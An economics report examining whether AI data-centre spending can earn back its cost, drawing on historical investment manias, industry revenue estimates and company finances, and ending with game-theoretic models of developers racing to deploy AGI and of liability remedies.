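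However, this defence is incomplete unless it includes what else the money could have built. A fibre cable that nobody needs for ten years may be useful eventually, but the same money might have paid for something useful immediately. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) describes the roughly $100 billion spent on American long-distance fibre as wasted, even though the cables worked.

Caballero makes a stronger claim for booms. In his model, a share price that turns out to be too high can move the economy permanently to a richer state that it would never have reached if investors had priced everything correctly.

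As AI shifts income towards the owners of capital, they get richer and save a larger share of their income. This saving eventually leads them to accept lower returns, which makes it worthwhile to maintain a much larger stock of capital. The economy can therefore settle in one of two states, either with little capital and high required returns or with a lot of capital and low ones.

Correct pricing can't take the economy from the first state to the second. The high-capital state makes sense only once the capital exists and its owners are rich, and while capital is scarce, investors have no good reason to pay the prices that would get it built. Excessive optimism can lead them to pay those prices. If investors believe that AI will earn an extra return, they bid up the price of existing capital until it exceeds the cost of building more, so companies build more.

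The extra return never arrives, and investors gradually learn this. In the model, their belief after t years is

starting belief / (1 + h × t),

where h is the speed at which they learn. In Caballero's numerical example, investors start by expecting an extra 5 percentage points a year. The stock of capital has to grow by about 11 percent to pass the point where the richer state can sustain itself. When h is 0.05, the belief takes 20 years to halve, and the economy gets there. When h is 1, the belief halves in a single year and the attempt fails. Share prices then drop, companies stop replacing everything that wears out, and the stock of capital shrinks back to where it began.

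Workers don't end up worse off in this model. If the boom succeeds, their share of income falls but their wages rise. If it fails, their wages return to the original level. Investors fund the construction by consuming less, for a return they never receive in full, much as happened to railway shareholders. The result for workers depends on the model's assumption that everyone stays employed.

The mechanism works only if rich owners save an increasing share of their wealth. Otherwise the economy has only one state it can settle into, and overpriced shares have no lasting effect. AI also has to absorb a great deal of capital before it runs into limits on power, data or companies' ability to reorganise. Caballero chose his numbers to illustrate the two outcomes and didn't fit them to the real economy. His model is a good reason not to assume that an AI crash would undo everything the boom had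 built, but it gives no estimate of how likely the good outcome is.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Books about manias mostly cover the ones that ended badly, so an investor who reads only those will conclude that every boom does. Odlyzko found a large exception in an earlier British railway boom, in the 1830s. Relative to the economy, it cost the equivalent of about $2 trillion for the United States in 2010. Shares crashed, and by January 1840 a group of railways that had cost their shareholders £18 million was worth £14.9 million. But the lines opened and attracted traffic, and dividends on 52 established railways rose from 4.3 percent of the money invested in early 1843 to 7.3 percent in 1847. A shareholder in the London and South Western Railway who had put in £95.50 by the end of 1843 had shares worth £172.

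Sceptics of Britain's railways in 1840 were wrong, even though share prices at the time seemed to support them. The railways' success then helped to cause the disaster of the 1840s, because investors had learned to ignore sceptics. Forecasts can also be far too low. In the early 1980s, the consultancy McKinsey told the telephone company AT&T to expect 800,000 American mobile subscribers by 2000, but there were more than 100 million.

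A few companies may survive a boom that ends badly and repay the investors who picked them, but they are hard to identify in advance. Google's founders argued in 1998 that advertising would bias search engines against their users, and then built one of the world's most successful companies on search advertising. If they couldn't foresee their own business model, outside investors had little chance. The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki told Nolan that he expects AI to produce larger companies than any before it, but that many start-ups now worth billions "are going to go to zero". Both could easily be true, since a few companies account for most of the stock market's long-run gains.

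AI investors have much less time to wait for demand than railway investors had. A railway built 20 years too early still had its tunnels and embankments when the traffic arrived, and unused fibre also stays useful in the ground. AI chips lose their value sooner because newer ones soon do the same work for much less money and electricity. Large cloud companies write off their servers over roughly five or six years. Buildings and grid connections last longer, so a failed AI boom would leave something useful behind, but probably a smaller share of the investment than railways or fibre did.

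Short-lived chips also make the good outcome Caballero describes harder to reach. His example assumes that capital wears out at 5 percent a year. If companies invest 10 percent of the existing stock each year, the stock grows by about 5 percent a year and passes his 11 percent threshold in a little over two years. If a fifth of the stock wears out each year, the same investment leaves it shrinking by 10 percent a year. Companies would have to invest more than twice as much to make similar progress, and investors would have to stay optimistic while paying for it. One advantage of short-lived chips is that a glut of them doesn't last as long as a glut of railways.

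The strongest reason to expect a better result this time is how quickly revenue is growing. Railway revenue grew about 2.5-fold in the seven years after 1845, but investors needed it to grow tenfold. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than sevenfold in seven months, from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $65 billion at the end of July, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Nolan. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3 cents per dollar of sales, compared with losses of about 30 cents per dollar for the internet companies of 1999.

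But investors may already be paying for much of that growth in advance. The internet companies of October 1999 were worth 21 times their annual sales. At $2 trillion, Anthropic would be worth about 31 times its annualised July revenue. If its revenue doubled again, which might happen fairly soon, that multiple would fall to about 15. But Cisco was also a growing business with real customers, and its growth didn't make up for the excessive price its shareholders had paid.

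The £60 million in revenue that railway investors hoped for came to a little over 10 percent of British GDP, and British railways took 60 years to reach even 6 percent. In the cautious version of the running example, customers pay $13.4 trillion a year for AI, which is about 11 percent of world output today. AI has one large advantage over the railways. Employers already pay $30 trillion for the work in the AI example, so they could pay the $13.4 trillion out of what they saved on wages. Odlyzko points out that the hoped-for railway revenue would have had to come from entirely new economic activity instead of existing spending on other transport, largely because railways increased the demand for horses. The money for a very large AI industry therefore exists, which was not true of the railways in 1845. But the railways' customers and lenders did well even while ordinary shareholders earned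 less than they would have on government bonds, and AI developers could likewise find the revenue and still have little left for their owners.

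## What today's AI spending needs to earn

Several economists have estimated how much customers would have to pay for AI each year to justify what companies spend on data centres. Most of their estimates lie between $1 trillion and $6 trillion, well below even the $13.4 trillion in the cautious version of the running example. But in that example AGI arrives in ten years, and chips bought today will be nearly worthless in about six. Unless AGI comes much sooner, revenue from ordinary AI products will have to cover the cost of those chips.

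The hope of replacing wages may still influence the spending. The Fortune commentary *The billion dollar justification* (2026) argues that AI companies have to promise economic upheaval because a tool that makes people 20 percent faster wouldn't attract billions in funding. Capex Watch's interactive calculator, *The Trillion-Dollar Capex Bet* (2026), treats the spending of five large companies as a bet on replacing white-collar wages. These are outsiders' interpretations, and some companies have a simpler reason to build, which is that their existing business is growing. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tens of thousands of tech workers are being laid off in 2026* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business grew 28 percent in a year, its fastest pace in 15 quarters.

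### From the cost of a data centre to its revenue

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on AI data centres that will be useful for five years, and that its shareholders and lenders require a return of 10 percent a year. As with a mortgage, equal yearly payments have to cover both the original sum and the return on it. After tax and running costs, the company needs

100 × 0.10 / (1 − 1/1.10^5) = $26.4 billion a year.

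Let power, staff and other running costs take 30 percent of revenue, and let the tax rate be 21 percent. The equipment loses a fifth of its value each year (depreciation), and the company can deduct this $20 billion from its taxable profit, which saves $4.2 billion in tax. Each dollar of revenue leaves 0.70 × 0.79 = 55.3 cents, so the revenue needed is

(26.4 − 4.2) / 0.553 = $40 billion a year.

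Over five years that is $200 billion, twice what the company spent. The company would then have earned a normal return but no economic profit.

| Change to the example | Revenue needed a year |
|---|---|
| None | $40 billion |
| A fifth of the money buys buildings that last 20 years | $36 billion |
| Investors require 13.5 percent | $44 billion |
| The data centres open a year late, with the chips already bought | $53 billion |
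| Running costs take half of revenue | $56 billion |
| Everything lasts three years | $60 billion |

Chip lifetime matters so much because chips and the equipment around them make up about 80 percent of a data centre's cost, according to Tully. Goldman Sachs assumes $80,500 per chip and $15 million per megawatt for the building, which puts the chips' share at a little under 60 percent. Delay also adds to costs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and that speed matters more than energy prices and tax incentives.

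New businesses rarely earn the same amount every year. If revenue doubled annually instead, it could start at $7 billion but would have to reach $116 billion in the fifth year. The early targets would look easy to meet, so investors might not discover that the forecast was wrong until the chips were almost worn out.

OpenAI (2024) described a planned five-gigawatt data centre with the same ratio of revenue to investment as the example, $40 billion a year on $100 billion. Building costs now look much higher. Krugman's *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026) quotes an estimate of $8.2 billion for a typical 200-megawatt training campus, which would make five gigawatts cost $205 billion. To keep the same ratio, each gigawatt would have to bring in about twice as much revenue as OpenAI assumed.

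### Estimates for the whole industry

Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings apply this kind of calculation to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026). They expect the six companies to spend $5.7 trillion on AI from 2026 to 2030, which would require between $13.1 trillion and $18.7 trillion of AI revenue over ten years. With the lower amount, the companies would break even after paying shareholders and lenders the return they require. With the higher amount, they would earn the same return as their existing businesses. Each dollar spent would have to bring in $2.30 to $3.30, compared with $2 in the example.

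Since 2024 the six companies have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI and earned $277 billion from it. Bernstein and Cummings put the gap at about a trillion dollars. Most of the equipment still has years of use left, so the gap isn't a loss of that size, though it is understated in one respect because revenue isn't profit. Their forward-looking estimate is more useful. To repay what they have already spent, the companies would need $520 billion to $850 billion of AI revenue next year, roughly three to four and a half times this year's.

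Revenue would have to triple or quadruple next year, according to the analysis that Peck (2026) reports in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*. Peck extends that growth to every year of the following decade, which can't be right, because tripling for ten years would multiply revenue about 59,000-fold. Peck also points out that the estimate assumes no meaningful rise in the cost of capital, although interest rates are rising.

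Callum Williams of The Economist compared several independent estimates. According to *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026), his results show that companies need an extra $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion in AI revenue a year by 2030, five to six times what they earn now. This implies they already earn about $500 billion, far more than the six companies' revenue this year, so the comparison must include more of the industry.

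Other estimates are further apart. The consulting firm Bain calculated in 2025 that AI companies would need $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short, according to Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025). A year later, Bain's figure was $6 trillion by 2031, according to Udinmwen's *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (2026). EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) describes a Columbia Business School model that covers only American data centres but includes three more years of construction than Bernstein and Cummings.

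| Estimate | Spending it covers | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capex Watch | $3.5–4 trillion by large cloud companies, through 2030 | $1.3–1.5 trillion a year |
| Bernstein and Cummings | $5.7 trillion by six companies, 2026–2030 | $13.1–18.7 trillion over ten years |
| Williams's comparison | Several estimates | $2.4–3.0 trillion extra a year by 2030 |
| Columbia model | Nearly $9 trillion in the United States, 2025–2032 | $3.55 trillion a year |
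| Bain in 2026 | An industry approaching $1.5 trillion a year | $6 trillion a year by 2031 |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from how much construction each includes, and some may come from where in the industry the analysts measure revenue. Based on its second-quarter accounts, Anthropic pays about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue to the companies that supply its computing. If all AI sales worked this way, customers would have to pay $5 trillion for data-centre owners to receive $2.4 trillion. That is close to Bain's figure, although many customers buy AI directly from the cloud companies. Adding the developers' revenue to the cloud companies' would count the same 48 cents twice.

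The consulting firm McKinsey expects about $7 trillion of infrastructure spending by 2030 to need $760 billion of profit a year, according to IANS's *AI could create $2.5 trillion in annual value globally* (2026). At a profit margin of 30 percent, that would take $2.5 trillion of annual revenue, which is within Williams's range. McKinsey also estimates that using AI in existing work could create $2.52 trillion of value a year, but that this would fall by $850 billion if deployment became 30 percent more expensive. If the value is what users have left after paying for AI, a fall that large implies they would spend at least $2.8 trillion a year on deployment. That is more than the revenue needed, which is encouraging for AI companies, but some of it would go on staff and reorganisation, so they might still not earn enough.

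### How $2.5 trillion became 250 million jobs

In October 2026 several websites reported that AI would have to replace 250 million jobs to pay for its data centres. The claim seems to come from *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (Ivezic, 2026), published on 26 September by Marin Ivezic, who writes about technology and security. He wrote that $2.5 trillion a year could mean 25 million jobs or 250 million, depending on how much of AI's value the AI companies keep.

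The calculation is

jobs replaced = revenue needed / revenue per job.

To earn $2.5 trillion by replacing jobs that pay $100,000, AI companies have to replace 250 million jobs if they receive a tenth of each salary, but only 25 million if they receive all of it. Retellings tended to leave out the share of salary assumed. *AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs* (Blake, 2026) equates $2.5 trillion with 250 million jobs paying $100,000 each, but those salaries add up to $25 trillion. The headline of *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* (Collins, 2026) calls replacing 250 million jobs "the only way to solve it".

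In the running example, AI work costs a fifth of the wage, so a $100,000 job would bring in $20,000 and the industry would have to replace 125 million such jobs. But employers buy 2.2 times as much work at the lower price, which raises revenue per job to about $44,700 and reduces the number of jobs to 56 million. Revenue from work that nobody was doing before needn't come from replacing jobs.

Comparing the total with the 159 million people on American payrolls is also misleading, because AI companies sell worldwide. But most of the world's jobs pay far less than $100,000. At the global average of about $17,000, AI companies would have to replace about 146 million jobs even if they received the entire wage. *The $4.4 Trillion Question* (Clapham, 2026) suggests that the boom may need only 10 million job losses. Because estimates range from 10 million to 250 million, these calculations are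 poor forecasts of unemployment. They are mainly useful for showing how much the required revenue depends on the price of AI work.

### What companies are earning and borrowing

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times what it was a year earlier. Fortune's November report on the company's filing also gives a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of which was a non-cash accounting charge on notes that investors can exchange for shares. The operating loss of $567 million is a much better measure of how the business is doing.

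Anthropic had 950 business customers spending over $100,000 a year in September 2025 and now has 11,900, according to Tully. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, and it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment because it rents most of its computing. Bernstein and Cummings emphasise that Anthropic lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, more than twice Uber's 2016 loss as a share of revenue. That comparison is already out of date, because Anthropic lost only about 3 cents per dollar in the third quarter.

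Anthropic's commitments are harder to dismiss, because the contracts it can't cancel come to $441 billion, or six and a half years of sales at the third-quarter rate. Fortune reported that its total spending commitments had reached about $895 billion by November. Tully adds that Anthropic has begun to buy some of its own chips, which would leave it owning equipment that loses value quickly.

Larger companies are spending even more each year. 24/7 Wall St. reported in May that four of them accounted for $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, and that Amazon's was $44.2 billion in the first quarter, up 77 percent. Many of the customers who are expected to pay for this have yet to benefit. *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* (Moore, 2026) reports an Apollo economist's view that only technology companies have gained financially so far.

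Companies used to pay for most of their data centres out of their own profits. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a shift towards debt, including private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks). It judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but noted that share prices had risen far above what debt markets implied. Cloud companies also rely increasingly on landlords and special-purpose vehicles, according to research by the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, summarised by Markus' Academy in *Data Centers*. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company that might own one data centre and borrow against its future rent.

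By late November the Bank of England was more worried. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a developer that uses the money to buy that company's chips. The chip maker's sales then look healthy even if few outside customers are paying.

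AI shares had already fallen sharply. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq dropped 5.5 percent on 5 November, to about 12 percent below its October record. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and new political limits on data centres. Lower share prices also make data centres more expensive to fund. A company worth $2 trillion can raise $100 billion by selling new shares worth 5 percent of its value, but if its value falls to $1.5 trillion, it has to sell 6.7 percent.

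### The case for spending much more

Williams's comparison requires revenue to grow five- or sixfold in four years, which is 50 to 57 percent a year. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47 percent in a single quarter. It can't keep that up for long, and part of its growth came from taking business from rivals, but an industry with customers like these could plausibly grow by half each year for a while. Bessemer Venture Partners expects cloud computing revenue to rise from $450 billion to more than $3 trillion, though it invests in technology companies and so has an interest in that forecast.

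Patient investors might also accept a later payoff. In November 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) forecast nearly $4 trillion of spending and just under $2 trillion of revenue by 2030, with yearly revenue overtaking yearly spending in 2032 and large gains after that. Peck reports that Goldman Sachs found revenue still below the break-even level but was optimistic about the eventual return. Cummings also expects trillions of dollars of profit eventually, but not soon enough to justify the current pace of spending. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about timing, which matters because investors need more profit the longer they wait. At a required return of 10 percent, making up for $100 billion of missing profit next year would take $146 billion of extra profit four years later.

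*Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a more dramatic scenario published by Anthropic, in which AI raises American GDP by 32 percent, to $44.4 trillion in four years. That would add about $11 trillion of output, and AI companies would meet Williams's requirement if they earned roughly a quarter of that as revenue. However, this is one of Anthropic's most extreme scenarios, and the company has a lot to gain if investors believe it.

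Wachter and Wachter infer from companies' investment that they expect long-run growth of about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. These are the expectations that would make the spending sensible, so they aren't evidence that it is. In their model, the return investors require on shares also rises by about 3.5 percentage points. The 13.5 percent row in the data-centre example uses this higher return, so a better outlook for growth raises the revenue needed by about a tenth.

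Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, supports much larger investment than today's. In the model, spending on computing makes AI more capable, more capable AI automates more tasks, and automation raises output, which pays for more computing. Economists use the model to find the investment path that does most for households' consumption over time. AI eventually automates so much work that giving up a good deal of consumption now is worthwhile.

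GATE and the revenue estimates serve different purposes. In the cautious version of the running example, buyers gain $33 trillion a year and AI developers make $1.34 trillion of economic profit. Even if displaced workers permanently lost half of their former $30 trillion in annual pay, society would be about $19 trillion a year better off, which is 14 times the developers' profit. A government that cared about everyone could therefore reasonably want far more investment than shareholders should be willing to fund. This conclusion depends on more computing reliably leading to more automation. If progress stalled at useful assistants, both the social gain and the revenue would be much smaller.

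A developer might instead see today's spending as buying a better chance at AGI. In the earlier valuation, one company was worth $0.8 trillion under cautious business assumptions and $29 trillion under favourable ones, so raising its chance of the favourable outcome by one percentage point would be worth about $280 billion. Someone who thought the winner would own the full $1,000 trillion would value the same percentage point at $10 trillion, and might approve data centres that could never repay their cost.

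### Who loses if the forecast is wrong

Shareholders lose first if the spending proves a mistake, but some companies could survive it much more easily than others. Google can cover losses on AI from its advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to cover theirs. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* identifies AI developers and companies that specialise in renting out computing power as the most exposed if financing dries up.

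In a February 2026 interview quoted in Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if he bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion. The same 20 percent shortfall, with costs unchanged, would have turned Anthropic's $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a loss of about $1.3 billion.

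Losses can also reach people who never chose to invest in AI. If a special-purpose vehicle's tenant stops paying rent, the vehicle's lenders are left with a data centre full of ageing chips, and they may be managing other people's savings. Columbia Business School quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as saying that the United States would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers", so people well outside the AI industry could lose their jobs if spending on data centres suddenly stopped.

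Krugman is more concerned about what the money would otherwise have built. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of fixed assets, so $8 billion invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs, compared with about 100 in a finished data centre. The comparison leaves out construction work and whatever customers gain from AI, and an extra $8 billion wouldn't necessarily create jobs at the average rate. But if data centres are displacing other investment, as Krugman argues, they hold back other businesses even if AI succeeds.

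Overestimating demand for AI would cost companies less if they could resell their equipment at a good price. Suppose a $100 billion data centre will be worth $180 billion if demand is strong and $40 billion if it is weak. A company that thinks these outcomes are equally likely values it at $110 billion and builds. If the true chance of strong demand is only 20 percent, the data centre is worth $68 billion on average, which is $32 billion less than it cost. If the company could resell the equipment for $80 billion whenever demand was weak, the average value would be $100 billion and it would break even. But when demand for AI is weak, many other companies would also be trying to sell their chips, which would push down resale prices.

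Waiting a year could avoid much of the loss. If the company would know by then whether demand was strong, it could build only in that case. Even at its own optimistic odds, waiting would be worth

0.5 × (180 − 100) / 1.10 = $36 billion,

compared with $10 billion from building immediately. Competition can reverse this. If rivals would take enough customers during that year to cut the value of the strong case from $180 billion to $120 billion, waiting would be worth only $9 billion, and the company would build at once.

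## How a believed prize changes the decision to deploy

Building a data centre too early mostly costs its investors money, but deploying an unsafe AGI could harm everyone, including the developer. That gives a developer a selfish reason to test its system properly. It also has a reason to hurry, because a rival might deploy first and take the prize. The prize is how much better off a developer would be if it won the race than if it didn't. The larger a developer believes the prize to be, the more risk it will accept to deploy first.

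### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this trade-off. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

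A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all n teams choose the same safety level. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But if it would have won anyway, it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

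s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n).

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of a disaster when μ is 1.

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 78% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

Extra rivals increase the danger because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Races that depend more on skill (a higher μ) are safer. If μ is 2, two teams choose complete safety even with an enmity of 1.

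Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of success at 1, so a bigger prize matters in their model only if it changes enmity, which it probably would. If winning is worth $4 billion to a developer and a rival's success is worth $2 billion to it, its enmity is 0.5. If it wrongly believes that winning is worth $20 billion, but still expects $2 billion from a rival's success, its enmity is 0.9. When two developers both make this mistake, the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 44 percent.

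Information can also make the race more dangerous. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, setting its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the average chance of a disaster is 42 percent instead of zero.

### Why the size of the danger can drop out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at the moment of deployment. Two developers can each deploy AGI, and one of them goes first. AGI is worth V if it is safe, which has probability p, and deploying it costs I. The follower gets a share S of the value. If the AGI is unsafe, each developer suffers a loss D. The expected payoffs are

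leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I,
follower: SpV − (1 − p)D.

Both contain the expected loss (1 − p)D, because an unsafe AGI harms both developers no matter who deployed it. Leading is better than following when the difference between the payoffs is positive. The expected loss cancels, leaving

V > I / ((1 − 2S)p).

This is the preemption threshold, above which a developer deploys to get ahead of its rival. D drops out because a developer can't avoid the danger by letting its rival go first.

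Deployment is worth its own risk only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires

V > (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p).

This break-even threshold does depend on D, because it compares deploying with a world in which nobody deploys. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A developer in this range expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more by following. A larger D raises the break-even threshold without changing the preemption threshold, so a worse catastrophe widens the range.

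Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, unsafe AGI costs each developer $1,000 billion, and the follower gets nothing. The preemption threshold is 100/0.5, or $200 billion. The break-even threshold is (100 + 500)/0.5, or $1,200 billion.

### What an inflated value does to the decision

Tan assumes that developers know V, the value of AGI. This report extends his work by applying his thresholds to a developer that gets V wrong. Suppose AGI is worth $600 billion, but the developer believes it is worth $3,000 billion. This fivefold error is much smaller than the 36-fold gap between the cautious and favourable valuations of one company.

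| Outcome for the developer | True value, $600 billion | Believed value, $3,000 billion |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | Loses $300 billion | Gains $900 billion |
| Its rival deploys first | Loses $500 billion | Loses $500 billion |
| They race, with even odds of being first | Loses $400 billion | Gains $200 billion |
| Neither deploys | $0 | $0 |

If the rival is certain to deploy, correcting the valuation wouldn't stop this race by itself. Even a developer with the right valuation would deploy first, because losing $300 billion is better than losing $500 billion.

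The mistake matters a great deal if the developers could agree to hold back. At the true value, both would much prefer no deployment to a race, so both should want an agreement. But at the believed value, racing looks $200 billion better than holding back, so the developer would turn the agreement down.

It also matters when the rival might not deploy. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if the developer waits. When the follower gets nothing, deploying is better than waiting if

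V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − p)D) / p.

This equals the preemption threshold when q is 1 and the break-even threshold when q is 0. At the true value of $600 billion, the developer should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to deploy. At the believed value of $3,000 billion, it deploys regardless of what it thinks the rival will do. A cautious rival that notices this has less reason to stay cautious.

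A developer that overestimates AGI's value fivefold behaves as if every threshold were a fifth as high. It would deploy to beat a rival if AGI were really worth $40 billion, and would deploy even without a rival if AGI were really worth $240 billion.

### When the danger counts again

D cancels only if the rival would deploy anyway, and at the same risk. Suppose the rival's AGI is 70 percent likely to be safe. Following then costs $300 billion on average instead of $500 billion, and the preemption threshold rises from $200 billion to $600 billion. Waiting can also allow time for research. If the rival would spend another year raising the chance that its AGI is safe from 50 to 65 percent, the threshold would be $500 billion.

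A developer that considers itself the safer one has the opposite incentive. If it gives its rival's AGI only a 40 percent chance of being safe, it will deploy first for any positive V. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", which equals D times the difference in safety. The developers most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore hurry the most. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who can all believe their own company is the safest even though at most one of them is right.

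Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result by letting both sides choose whether to race. In their model, two countries each pick a normal pace or an accelerated one with fewer precautions. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore pays only if

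(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With A at 1,000, B at 200 and x at 0.2, the left side is 240. If c is 100, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is 300, neither country gains by accelerating while the other holds back. A large enough danger can therefore keep both careful. But if both overestimate A fivefold, the left side becomes 1,440 and they are back in the dilemma.

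Both models advise racing if a rival is already racing, because the shared loss is then unavoidable. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race starts, and that once a race is under way, the rival's acceleration is the default. This may describe the present accurately, but it assumes an answer to the most important question, which is whether rivals would slow down if they could see each other doing so. Abraham and colleagues accept that restraint requires a reliable way to check whether rivals are slowing down.

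The paper also considers a version in which the countries choose repeatedly and AGI might arrive in any round. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent per round, the race for AGI is weighted only a ninth as heavily as the profits earned along the way. With c at 100, careful development has to earn 16 more per round than accelerating against a careful rival would. If the countries overestimate A fivefold, that margin rises to 149.

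The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies similar reasoning to the probability of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, building AGI while the rival pauses is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10 percent. Above that, each side prefers to wait if the other waits. Someone who believes the gain from winning is five times its actual size would accept a risk of up to 36 percent. One reader commented that the head of an AI company might also see AGI as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. The prize could then look enormous to that person regardless of what AGI earned. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study of the same race between countries, also concludes that adding cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

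In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue that danger can restrain a developer even if its rival never slows down. In their model, two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances steadily. The hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet, depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. If the leader pauses, everyone is safer until the rival catches up. A pause has no such benefit in Tan's model.

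Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's progress, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing all the time doesn't make sense for a firm, even if its rival does so. Between these limits, either restraint or constant racing can last. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so the firms could sustain restraint at a constant hazard of 0.9. If both wrongly believed that α was 3, the limits would be 1 and 1.5, and they could not sustain restraint at the same hazard.

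Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous seems to contradict this, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does later. Real developers revise their plans all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to whether transparency would help.

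Tan also makes the strong assumption that victory is near-total, with S close to zero. That may fit a military contest between states, but it's doubtful for a company whose rivals catch up within months. If the follower gets 30 percent of the value, the preemption threshold rises from $200 billion to $500 billion, and the break-even threshold from $1,200 billion to about $1,714 billion. At the true value of $600 billion, the advantage of going first over following then falls from $200 billion to $20 billion, but a developer that believes the prize is worth $3,000 billion still sees an advantage of $500 billion.

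In all these models, a larger prize can override caution to some extent, but the models differ in how much the danger discourages deployment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how the prize and the danger each affect the speed of development.

### Making the deployer pay

Tan's first remedy is a private liability, a penalty that only the developer who deploys an unsafe AGI has to pay. Because the follower doesn't pay it, it doesn't cancel. If the penalty is P and the follower gets nothing, the preemption threshold becomes

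V > (I + (1 − p)P) / p.

The two developers together gain from deployment only if V covers the cost and both of their expected losses. In the example, V must be at least (100 + 2 × 500)/0.5, or $2,200 billion. A penalty of 2D, or $2,000 billion, raises the preemption threshold to the same level. Both calculations leave out harm to everyone else, so even this penalty would be too low for society.

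No court could collect the penalty after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Tan therefore proposes that developers hand over the money before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Because that loss would be certain, a $1,000 billion deposit would deter a developer as much as a 50 percent chance of losing $2,000 billion.

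No developer could post a deposit that size, and Tan accepts that 2D is out of reach when D is the cost of global ruin. A smaller penalty would still help, since in the example $200 billion would double the preemption threshold to $400 billion. But an inflated valuation makes any penalty less effective. A developer that believes AGI is worth $3,000 billion would deploy despite the full $2,000 billion penalty, and deterring it would take more than $2,800 billion. A regulator who considered only the possible harm would set the penalty too low to deter the developers who overvalue AGI the most.

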